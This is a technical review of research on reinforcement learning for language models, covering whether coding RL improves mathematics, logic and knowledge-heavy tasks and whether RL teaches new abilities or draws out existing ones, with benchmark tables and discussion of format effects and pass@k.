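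Strictly, only the induction exercises are coding RL, since the other two reward a model for reasoning about a program instead of writing one. That may be why those two helped so much. Tracing a variable's value through a loop is a lot like working through a calculation, more so than choosing an algorithm for a contest problem. A pretraining study, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), suggests something similar. Training on standalone programs improved programming but competed with complex mathematical reasoning, and text that mixed code or mathematics with explanation accounted better for the reasoning gains often attributed to code.

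The gain in mathematics also grew with the size of the Coder model, from 7.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 22.8 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, gained far less, going from 3.4% to 6.8%. Training it directly on mathematics raised its score only to 7.2%. The large gains may therefore depend on how much mathematics Qwen models saw in pretraining.

### Models that already reason well

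These 7-billion-parameter experiments from 2025 are early evidence, because most started from models with little training in long reasoning, whereas developers now usually teach a model to reason by imitation before they begin RL. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from two such models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used RL to train each model on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 coding problems. They measured coding ability with LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Its version number shows which period the problems come from.

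The code stage raised LiveCodeBench v5 scores by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. Neither model's score on AIME 2024 or AIME 2025 changed by more than 1.0 point. Each score averages 64 attempts per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points on AIME 2024, so the code stage had no noticeable effect on mathematics. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) similarly reports that, over 4,000 updates of coding RL, mathematical accuracy stayed close to the level reached in earlier mathematics training.

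In both cases, though, earlier mathematics training had already produced the easy gains. DeepCoder-14B is a better test, because another team trained it with coding RL directly from the 14-billion-parameter checkpoint that Chen and colleagues used. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, it scored 71.0% on AIME24 and 56.1% on AIME25, against 69.7% and 50.2% for the checkpoint. Coding RL alone therefore added 1.3 and 5.9 points, while mathematics RL from the same checkpoint added 6.9 and 13.2.

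Code-only RL did not improve a stronger starting model's mathematics. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 79.6% on AIME25 after imitation training alone. Code-only RL raised its LiveCodeBench v6 score from 64.6% to 70.8% but left its AIME25 score at 79.2%. Mathematics-only RL raised LiveCodeBench to 68.6% and AIME25 to 83.1%. The developers continued each run until it stopped improving and reported its best results, so the lack of transfer was not due to a short training run. They used only mathematics in the released model's RL because adding a code stage lowered its average over a wider set of benchmarks.

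Newer work has done little to extend these comparisons to larger models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then repeats the run with 5,000 coding problems added, but has no run on code alone. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tests models of up to 32 billion parameters, but with only 3,000 examples per subject. The open models that now lead on coding are far larger, and also better trained. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that their size may increase transfer, while *Falcon-H1R* suggests that their better training may reduce it.

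### Two explanations of the link

Researchers disagree about why training on one subject helps with the other. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, mathematics RL alone raised LiveCodeBench v5 scores by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger. They sorted the problems by topic, using LeetCode's tags for some and another model's labels for the rest. Scores rose on every topic, but most on counting, combinatorics and other mathematics. The later code stage added more on strings, graphs and simulation, which depend on careful implementation. They attribute the gain from mathematics RL to the mathematics in many contest problems.

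Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, prefer to explain such gains by problem difficulty. They compared RL on mathematics with RL on code and found that each improved scores on AIME24, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench v5. They then compared success rates before and after training on every problem outside the trained subject. The gains followed difficulty more closely than topic, and were largest on problems that the starting model already solved fairly often.

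After reading the trained models' answers, Liu and colleagues reported that the models organized their solutions more clearly, made better use of their own earlier steps and took more care with edge cases. The last change was especially clear after coding RL. This makes sense because a program that doesn't handle an empty list will fail a hidden test. A proof or calculation that omits the case of zero is wrong for much the same reason, so a model may well learn care with edge cases from code and then use it in mathematics.

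The two teams disagree less than Liu and colleagues suggest. Chen and colleagues reported improvement on every topic, and their explanation covers only how mathematics training affects code. It doesn't explain why practice with strings and graphs would help with AIME.

The difficulty pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. If training tripled the odds of success on every problem, a problem that the model used to solve 2% of the time would rise to about 6%, while one that it solved 50% of the time would rise to 75%. The second problem would gain far more percentage points even though training had helped equally on both. Separating the two explanations would require comparing mathematical and non-mathematical coding problems that were equally difficult for the starting model.

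### Comparing the two directions

Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) has the most balanced comparison of transfer from code to mathematics and from mathematics to code. Mistral prepared about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 coding problems, and trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model on each subject. Code-only RL raised the AIME24 score from 32.2% to 49.7%, and mathematics-only RL raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 22.7% to 38.3%. The gains were similar, at 17.5 and 15.6 points.

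Coding RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 20.0 points and the AIME24 score by 17.5, while mathematics RL raised AIME24 by 30.3 points and LiveCodeBench by 15.6. Which one transferred better depends on the comparison. Relative to the gain in the trained domain, coding RL transferred better, with a ratio of 0.88 (17.5/20.0) against 0.51 (15.6/30.3) for mathematics RL. Relative to the gain from training directly on the target domain, mathematics RL did better, because it produced 78% of coding RL's gain on LiveCodeBench (15.6/20.0), while coding RL produced 58% of mathematics RL's gain on AIME24 (17.5/30.3).

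Other experiments vary a great deal:

| Experiment | Starting model | Mathematics score after code-only RL | Coding score after mathematics-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7B base | 56.4 → 50.8 (MATH500) | 67.5 → 60.6 (HumanEval and MBPP) |
| Li and colleagues | 7B instruct | 69.0 → 72.0 (MATH500) | 72.9 → 65.8 (HumanEval and MBPP) |
| *Magistral* | 24B | 32.2 → 49.7 (AIME24) | 22.7 → 38.3 (LiveCodeBench v5) |
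| Chen and colleagues, with DeepCoder for code | 14B, trained to reason | 50.2 → 56.1 (AIME25) | 53.1 → 58.6 (LiveCodeBench v5) |
| *Falcon-H1R* | 7B, trained to reason | 79.6 → 79.2 (AIME25) | 64.6 → 68.6 (LiveCodeBench v6) |

Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training impairs coding, but their result for the base model is odd. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python functions, yet the score on one rose from 70.1% to 82.0% while the score on the other fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. A real loss of programming ability would probably have lowered both scores, so formats are again the likelier cause. Without these two rows, mathematics training improved coding every time, and code training improved mathematics in two cases out of three. Mathematics training therefore helped somewhat more consistently, but its gains were not clearly larger.

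*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar imbalance when training a small model to choose the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers also made the model better at choosing among programs, but training on programs gave only marginal and less stable gains on mathematics.

Part of the imbalance may come from the training material. Code gives a noisier training signal because its tests can be wrong. When Chen and colleagues added problems with faulty tests, the model stopped improving early, and when they added problems with tests weak enough for wrong programs to pass, its accuracy on the evaluation set suddenly dropped partway through training. Checking code is also slow. It took them 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs and 3.9 seconds to check the same number of mathematics answers. After filtering, they had nearly six times as many mathematics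 problems as coding problems, and Liu and colleagues had almost eight times as many. Mistral had nearly equal amounts of each, and its gains were also nearly equal. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that better and larger sets of coding problems would close some of the gap.

### Gains that need no code

RL on material unrelated to programming can also raise mathematics scores. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four subjects it was trained on. The proposed explanation is that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, which almost any RL helped the model to use.

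*Where and What to Reward?* found that every kind of RL it tested raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. RL on chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers without seeing any correct solutions, reached 79.2%, about the same as RL on mathematics. Better formatting can't explain the improvement, because format errors affected only 1.8% of answers to begin with, while the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to roughly 20%. Mathematics training kept a small advantage on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

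Even models that already reason well can improve at mathematics and coding through RL on other tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on AIME25 and 10.6 on LiveCodeBench v6 after RL on human preferences, although the developers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the prompts. They attribute the gains to shorter, less repetitive answers, which make it easier to finish within the length limit.

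These results complicate the general-skills view. Its supporters expect coding RL to improve mathematics, and it often does. But if training on chat prompts has the same effect, the improvement may come from learning to give a focused, complete answer rather than from the planning or debugging that programming involves. Most of the experiments in the table lack a training run on unrelated material, which could distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues included such runs, using puzzles, and the base model scored far higher on MATH500 after training on puzzles than after training on code.

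### Logic puzzles

Logic is harder than mathematics to improve by training on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles and hardly changed with training on other subjects, while MATH500 scores rose with training on every subject.

*GlyphBench* (2026) has the most useful recent comparison, although it mainly studies training on games shown to the model as grids of text symbols. It used the same algorithm to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. It then tested the copies on 31 kinds of task from the Reasoning Gym collection, including algebra, graphs and puzzles, with 9,300 attempts per model. Training on games raised accuracy by 7.4 points over the starting model. The reported differences imply gains of about 6.3 points from mathematics and 2.9 from code.

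Training on code helped, but less than half as much as training on mathematics. Each figure comes from one training run, and the model trained on code improved more slowly and less steadily even on code, so it may have learned less that could transfer. Some of the gain probably also came from more answers finishing within the length limit. The starting model reached the longest limit on 22.6% of its answers, and all three kinds of training reduced that share.

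Training that improved logic didn't always improve mathematics either. The copy trained on games did best on Reasoning Gym, but it scored 78.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 78.6% before training.

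## Whether the gains are new ability or better use of existing ability

If RL on chat prompts can raise a mathematics score about as much as RL on mathematics, the model probably knew more mathematics than its original score showed. A score can rise after coding RL for three reasons. The model may have learned to put its answer where the grading program reads it. It may have started to rely on methods it already had but rarely used, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have learned to solve problems that were previously beyond its ability. One training run can have all three effects, and they can't be separated by comparing a single score before and after training.

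### How much of a gain is format

The clearest case is a model trained only on software issues. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the text of an issue and the full contents of the relevant files, and had it write an edit. The reward was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's edit and the patch the project's developers had accepted, or −1 if the edit was in the wrong format. They didn't run the code. For comparison, they trained a second copy by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same kind of issue, mixed with general coding and chat data.

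| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| CRUXEval-I (find a program's input) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval-O (predict a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

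RL raised mathematics scores by 10.5 points when answers had to be in the format specified in the prompt. The gain was 2.8 points when boxed answers, a common convention in mathematics, were also accepted. So 7.7 of the 10.5 points, nearly three quarters, came from using the specified format.

Format also explains the apparent damage from supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the model's mathematics score by 9.2 points under strict marking but raised it by 0.8 under lenient marking. Wei and colleagues conclude that RL taught general reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average at other tasks. In mathematics, though, the gap between the RL model and the supervised one shrinks from 19.7 points under strict marking to 2.0 under lenient marking.

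The CRUXEval gains are larger, but they are harder to interpret because there is no lenient score for them. Supervised fine-tuning also produced most of them, including 13.2 of the 13.6 points on predicting outputs, so most of the improvement did not require RL. On MMLU, which depends mostly on knowledge, RL added 0.3 points.

Even the improvement at fixing issues could have come mostly from learning to format edits correctly. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right files, the original model wrote a correctly formatted edit for 12.2% of issues and fixed 5.4%. After RL, the figures were 95.6% and 34.8%. About 44% of the correctly formatted edits therefore worked before training, and 36% afterwards. The original model wasn't necessarily better at repairs, since it may have managed the format mainly on easy issues. The supervised model had almost the same format accuracy as the RL model and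 fixed 29.6% of issues, so format can't explain the RL model's 5.2-point lead over it.

Learning to follow a format is still a kind of transfer. Training penalized only badly formed code edits, yet the model also became better at following an unrelated instruction about mathematics answers. The gains from this are limited, because once every answer is in the right form, the model can't improve any further this way.

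Format also tends to improve first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tracked its internal activity. The features that RL strengthened mostly represented things like step breaks and answer delimiters, and about 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps. When they artificially added those features to the original model, its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that RL had produced, but its lenient accuracy changed only modestly. A further 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Gains from short runs therefore deserve the most suspicion. But format isn't always the main cause, since format errors in *Where and What to Reward?* were too rare to explain the gain.

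### What the untrained model can do with many attempts

To distinguish elicitation from new ability, researchers give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, then its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%. With 100 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the easier problem and has an 87% chance of solving the harder one, so its pass@100 is 93%. Now suppose RL raises its success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers it on the harder one to zero. Its pass@1 rises to 45% because it solves the easier problem more reliably, but its pass@100 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the harder one.

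*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models scored higher than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows scores, in percent, from one of the paper's runs, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems.

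| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same thing happened in coding RL. Yue and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on 12,000 programming problems, and compared which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems it could solve before and after that training. The starting model could solve 23, and the trained model could solve 19 of those and one other.

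A guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test, so guessing probably doesn't explain a model's success at coding problems, even over hundreds of attempts. In mathematics, where an answer can be right by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very difficult problems. The starting model had solved 25 of these in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the starting model's abilities limit what RL can achieve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts.

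The decline in the table is weaker evidence for a general limit than it looks. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps would take the model through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones. Over the same steps, its pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points, out of a total drop of 5.2. This pattern looks a lot like memorization. However, models trained by several other groups also fell behind their starting models at high *k*, so repetition in this one run can't be the whole explanation.

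Later experiments give more direct evidence of elicitation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35%. That word contains no mathematics, so at least that part of the gain was elicitation. The other substitutions contributed more, but the base model could evidently carry out most of a solution when the trained model supplied a few of the tokens.

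### Replies, and where the dispute stands in 2026

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they studied were too short. ProRL, a project at NVIDIA, trained for much longer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but plateaued on others. NVIDIA's own paper *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that improvement stalled after thousands of training steps and that performance sometimes began to decline.

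Larger models show both effects. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a trillion-parameter base model on mathematics. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. Some of the early rise might come from the model learning the answer format, and their analysis doesn't separate this out. They believe RL can't supply a concept or proof technique that was missing from pretraining.

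The strongest evidence for new ability comes from experiments in which the researchers know everything the model has learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network on single-step rewrites of strings, then trained it with RL on a mixture of problems. For 40% of them, even the shortest step-by-step solution was too long for the 256 tokens the network could write, so it had to combine steps. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the network can rewrite "bae" as "a" in one move. The pretrained network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that had never appeared in pretraining.

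A second network, which only imitated its own successful attempts, learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. It copied the invalid steps in those attempts, whereas GRPO also made steps common in failed attempts less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result from training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

RL gave the network new ability in a useful but limited sense. After RL, the network passed the test that Yue and colleagues proposed, pass@1024. But it could already do every elementary step before RL, and it would not have needed shortcuts if it had been allowed to write more.

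Standard RL often fails to produce new ability because a group of attempts has no effect on the model if all of them fail. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from, and it proposes a curriculum as the remedy.

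In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues offered an explanation that fits both sides. They split a set of mathematics problems by difficulty and trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different parts. Training on the full set lowered pass@128 on all three test sets, by 0.9 to 5.1 points, and training on easy problems lowered it by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems raised it by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two test sets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the third.

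Those gains are tiny because larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more of the problems that the starting model had never solved, but forgot how to solve some others. In a subject it already knew well, the forgetting outweighed the newly solved problems. It would have little to forget in an unfamiliar subject, which may be why ProRL found expanded ability there.

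Some of the newly solved problems may have been within the starting model's ability, since a model that fails a problem 128 times might solve it in the next 128 attempts by chance. But chance would help every trained copy about equally, and the copy trained on hard problems did much better on them than the copy trained on the full set.

Other results from the same month support the view that RL draws out existing ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed which answers a model gave but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 could be a single problem, since the figures would fit a 30-problem test on which the model solved 20 before training and 19 after.

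Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics or artificial puzzles. For agentic coding RL, the main published result comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale training on realistic software tasks, during which the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor concludes that RL was widening the range of correct solutions as well as making success more likely. The company gives figures only in a chart, and its tests were all software tasks. Unlike in the run by Yue and colleagues, Cursor never trained on the same task twice, and this difference may matter a lot.

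On present evidence, RL seems able to create some new ability, but most of the improvement in ordinary runs looks like better use of ability the model already has. New ability seems to require hard problems that the model sometimes solves, enough variety to avoid memorization, and basic steps that the model already knows.

### Which subjects improve without their own training

If RL mostly elicits what a model already knows, RL on almost any subject should improve performance on subjects that pretraining covered well, while poorly covered subjects should need their own training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found something close to this. Its dataset, GURU, contains 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it).

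The GURU team trained copies of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The copies improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other domains. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and table problems only when they were trained on that same domain. The pattern was much the same at both sizes. A copy trained on all six domains did about as well as the single-domain copies, or better, in every domain, but it had six times as much training data.

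The team explains this by Qwen2.5 having seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining and much less of the other domains. They infer this rather than measure it, and difficulty could explain much of the pattern too. Within mathematics and code, easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval improved readily with training on other domains, while AIME24 and LiveCodeBench improved much less. Tasks with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Models tend to do badly on what they have rarely seen, so separating the two explanations would require a subject that is rare in pretraining but easy, or common but hard.

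In GURU, RL on writing programs did surprisingly little for simulation (predicting what programs do), although the two skills seem closely related. The SWE-RL model improved at this kind of prediction by more than 11 points, but it started as an instruct model and GURU's started as base models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that similarity of subject is a poor predictor of transfer.

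The GURU team also measured pass@k for models trained on the full dataset. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead, which the team takes as a sign that RL teaches new skills in unfamiliar subjects. However, zebra puzzles are an awkward example because scores on them can depend heavily on the prompt template. Sampling settings also affect the results, since the trained models' scores at high *k* improved when the team made their answers more random.

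### What each answer implies for transfer

Better formatting helps a lot when software has to read a model's answers, but very little when the reader is a person who can find the answer anyway. The gain should be largest in base models and almost absent in models that already follow instructions well.

Elicitation has much more room to produce gains. In Yue and colleagues' table, the model solved 28.3% of new problems in one attempt after 450 steps of RL, but before any RL it could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts. Coding RL could therefore keep improving performance in other subjects for a long time without teaching the model anything new about them. But those gains would not be specific to code if other training elicited the same ability, and their limit would depend on pretraining. Cursor has some direct evidence of this dependence within software. It gave copies of a smaller model three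 different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each through the same RL run. Copies that had become better at predicting code reached higher rewards.

The distinction between elicitation and new ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will finish the job about once in a million attempts, so it would almost always fail within the 1,024 attempts that pass@1024 allows. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates complex abilities in this way, by strengthening smaller ones that the model already has.

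This is probably the best reason to expect coding RL to produce large gains elsewhere, because agent work usually consists of long chains of steps. Practice in a code repository can make a model more reliable at following instructions or checking a result, which should help with any long job that depends on those steps. But if the job also includes a step that coding never exercises, such as judging whether a customer is telling the truth, the model will fail at that step as often as before, which limits the success rate of the whole job.

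## Whether coding RL helps or harms knowledge-heavy and open-ended work

Coding RL should help least, and might do harm, in medicine, law and everyday advice, because these depend on many steps that coding never exercises. In the better-trained models researchers have tested, it has made little difference. Some experiments report large losses, but mostly in small models or starting checkpoints that could barely answer the questions in the required form.

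### Five released models

Hu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, comparing 18 released models on 16 benchmarks: four of mathematics, seven of code and five of knowledge-heavy work. The knowledge-heavy benchmarks are PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact, in which the model judges whether a table supports a statement.

On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points on other kinds. The five models that trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. But across all 14 models that trained on code, mathematics or both, knowledge-heavy scores fell by 0.3 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between code and mathematics, which both require structured reasoning, but not to work that requires less structured reasoning and more factual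 knowledge.

These averages combine results from very different models. The table shows the change in points for each of the five code-only models. The Absolute Zero models generate their own exercises about programs.

| Model | Code tests | All other tests | MedQA | LegalBench | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, 1.5B | +4.6 | +4.0 | −1.9 | +3.1 | +6.0 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 3B | −6.3 | +2.6 | +3.9 | +4.1 | −2.8 |
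| Absolute Zero Coder, 7B | +30.1 | −23.3 | +16.2 | −44.2 | −7.6 |
| DeepCoder, 14B | −1.9 | −5.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −22.0 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 14B | +25.0 | +24.3 | +34.9 | +6.7 | +54.6 |

The 7B Absolute Zero model looks like the clearest case of harm, with a gain of 30 points on code and a loss of 23 elsewhere. Yet its scores rose on most of the other tests, including a jump from 11.4% to 80.1% on school mathematics problems. The loss comes almost entirely from LegalBench, where it went from 61.7% to 17.5%. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions, and no other test in this group fell by more than 7.6 points, so LegalBench must carry over 40% of the weight. (An appendix gives the overall loss as 38.8 points instead of 23.3, without explaining the difference.)

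I would be wrong to read that as a model forgetting the law.

Many LegalBench questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would probably score well above 17.5%. All three Absolute Zero models scored between 10% and 20% after training, which suggests that the grader couldn't read many of their answers.

The same problem inflates the gains of the 14B Absolute Zero model. Its starting checkpoint scored 4.3% on TabFact, where random guessing would score about 50%, and 7.6% on PubMedQA. RL raised those scores to 64.7% and 63.2%. Exercises about programs can't have taught the model that much medicine, so most of the gain must come from giving answers in a usable form.

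The 14B DeepCoder model is more informative because its starting checkpoint already did well, with 78.1% on MedQA and 81.9% on LegalBench. After coding RL, four of its five knowledge-heavy scores changed by 1 point or less, but FinBench fell from 72.0% to 50.0%, and the paper does not explain why. The model also lost 4.6 points on AIME24, although Chen and colleagues found a small gain for the same model. Hu and colleagues limited answers to about 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of its longer reasoning.

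### The controlled run

In their controlled study, Hu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 1.5B model on each domain, with one pass through the problems in 625 steps. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The code-trained copy improved on code, but its scores fell by statistically significant amounts on knowledge-heavy tests and on out-of-domain tests overall. The table gives the knowledge-heavy scores in percent and their unweighted average.

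| | Before RL | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-heavy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Plain average | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 50.3 |

All three kinds of training lowered the average, so the losses were not specific to code, which lowered it least. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions did worst, even though its reward on those questions rose by 71%.

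The losses are also small. With thousands of questions, a change of about a point can be statistically significant, and the significance test doesn't account for how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The model scored not far above chance on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, before the training, so it had little medical knowledge to lose.

The run's effect on programming was also uneven. The score on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, rose from 11.2% to 25.3%, but the score on HumanEval fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. The 1.5B DeepCoder model started from the same checkpoint, and Hu and colleagues copied its algorithm settings. It gained on code and on four of the five knowledge-heavy tests. Since two coding RL runs from one checkpoint moved knowledge scores in opposite directions, a single run can't show which result is typical.

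Longer training might do more harm. When Hu and colleagues extended the mathematics run to 1,200 steps, the drop in out-of-domain performance grew from 0.3 points at step 100 to 1.5 at the end, while the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7. Most of the change came in the first 600 steps or so. They didn't repeat this with code.

To explain the pattern, they compared how the three kinds of problem unfold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 test problems, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, setup, execution or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains with the Jeffreys divergence:

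*J* = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of one type of step in the two domains, and the sum runs over all types. If planning made up 20% of steps in one domain and 10% in the other, it would add 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to the sum. The divergence is zero when both domains have the same mix of steps. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy work, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy work. Planning mattered more in mathematics and code, while setting up the context mattered more in knowledge-heavy questions.

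This fits the finding that code helps mathematics more than it helps medicine. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it alone doesn't explain why training on knowledge-heavy questions improved mathematics while training on mathematics didn't improve knowledge-heavy scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser reasoning includes structured reasoning. A simpler possibility is that almost any RL helps a model use the mathematics it already knows, but that practice can't supply missing facts, such as those about a drug.

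### Open-ended answers

*Where and What to Reward?* varied the training prompts and the reward separately to find out what improves open-ended answers. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response by learned human preferences. None of the runs trained on programming problems alone, and code appears only in the tests, so the study bears on coding RL by analogy.

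Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. AlpacaEval has a judge model compare responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusts for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 harder prompts, against an older GPT-4. Scores are in percent.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
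| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts hardly affected mathematics or code scores. The MATH500 gains came mostly from fewer reasoning errors, but format may have mattered more on HumanEval. The mathematics run with a verifier scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the prompts, far below the untrained model, but it scored above 80% after later passes.

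Open-ended scores varied much more, from 29.9% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on web questions, so the prompts mattered as well as the reward. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, so scoring them with a reward model provides little training signal. The same is probably true of short coding problems, though large programs might differ more in ways a judge could assess.

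The size of the gap depends on the judge. The original judge gave the chat-trained model 61.2% and the mathematics-trained model 29.9%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them 21.9% and 8.9%. The chat-trained model scored higher with both judges, and it still did on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

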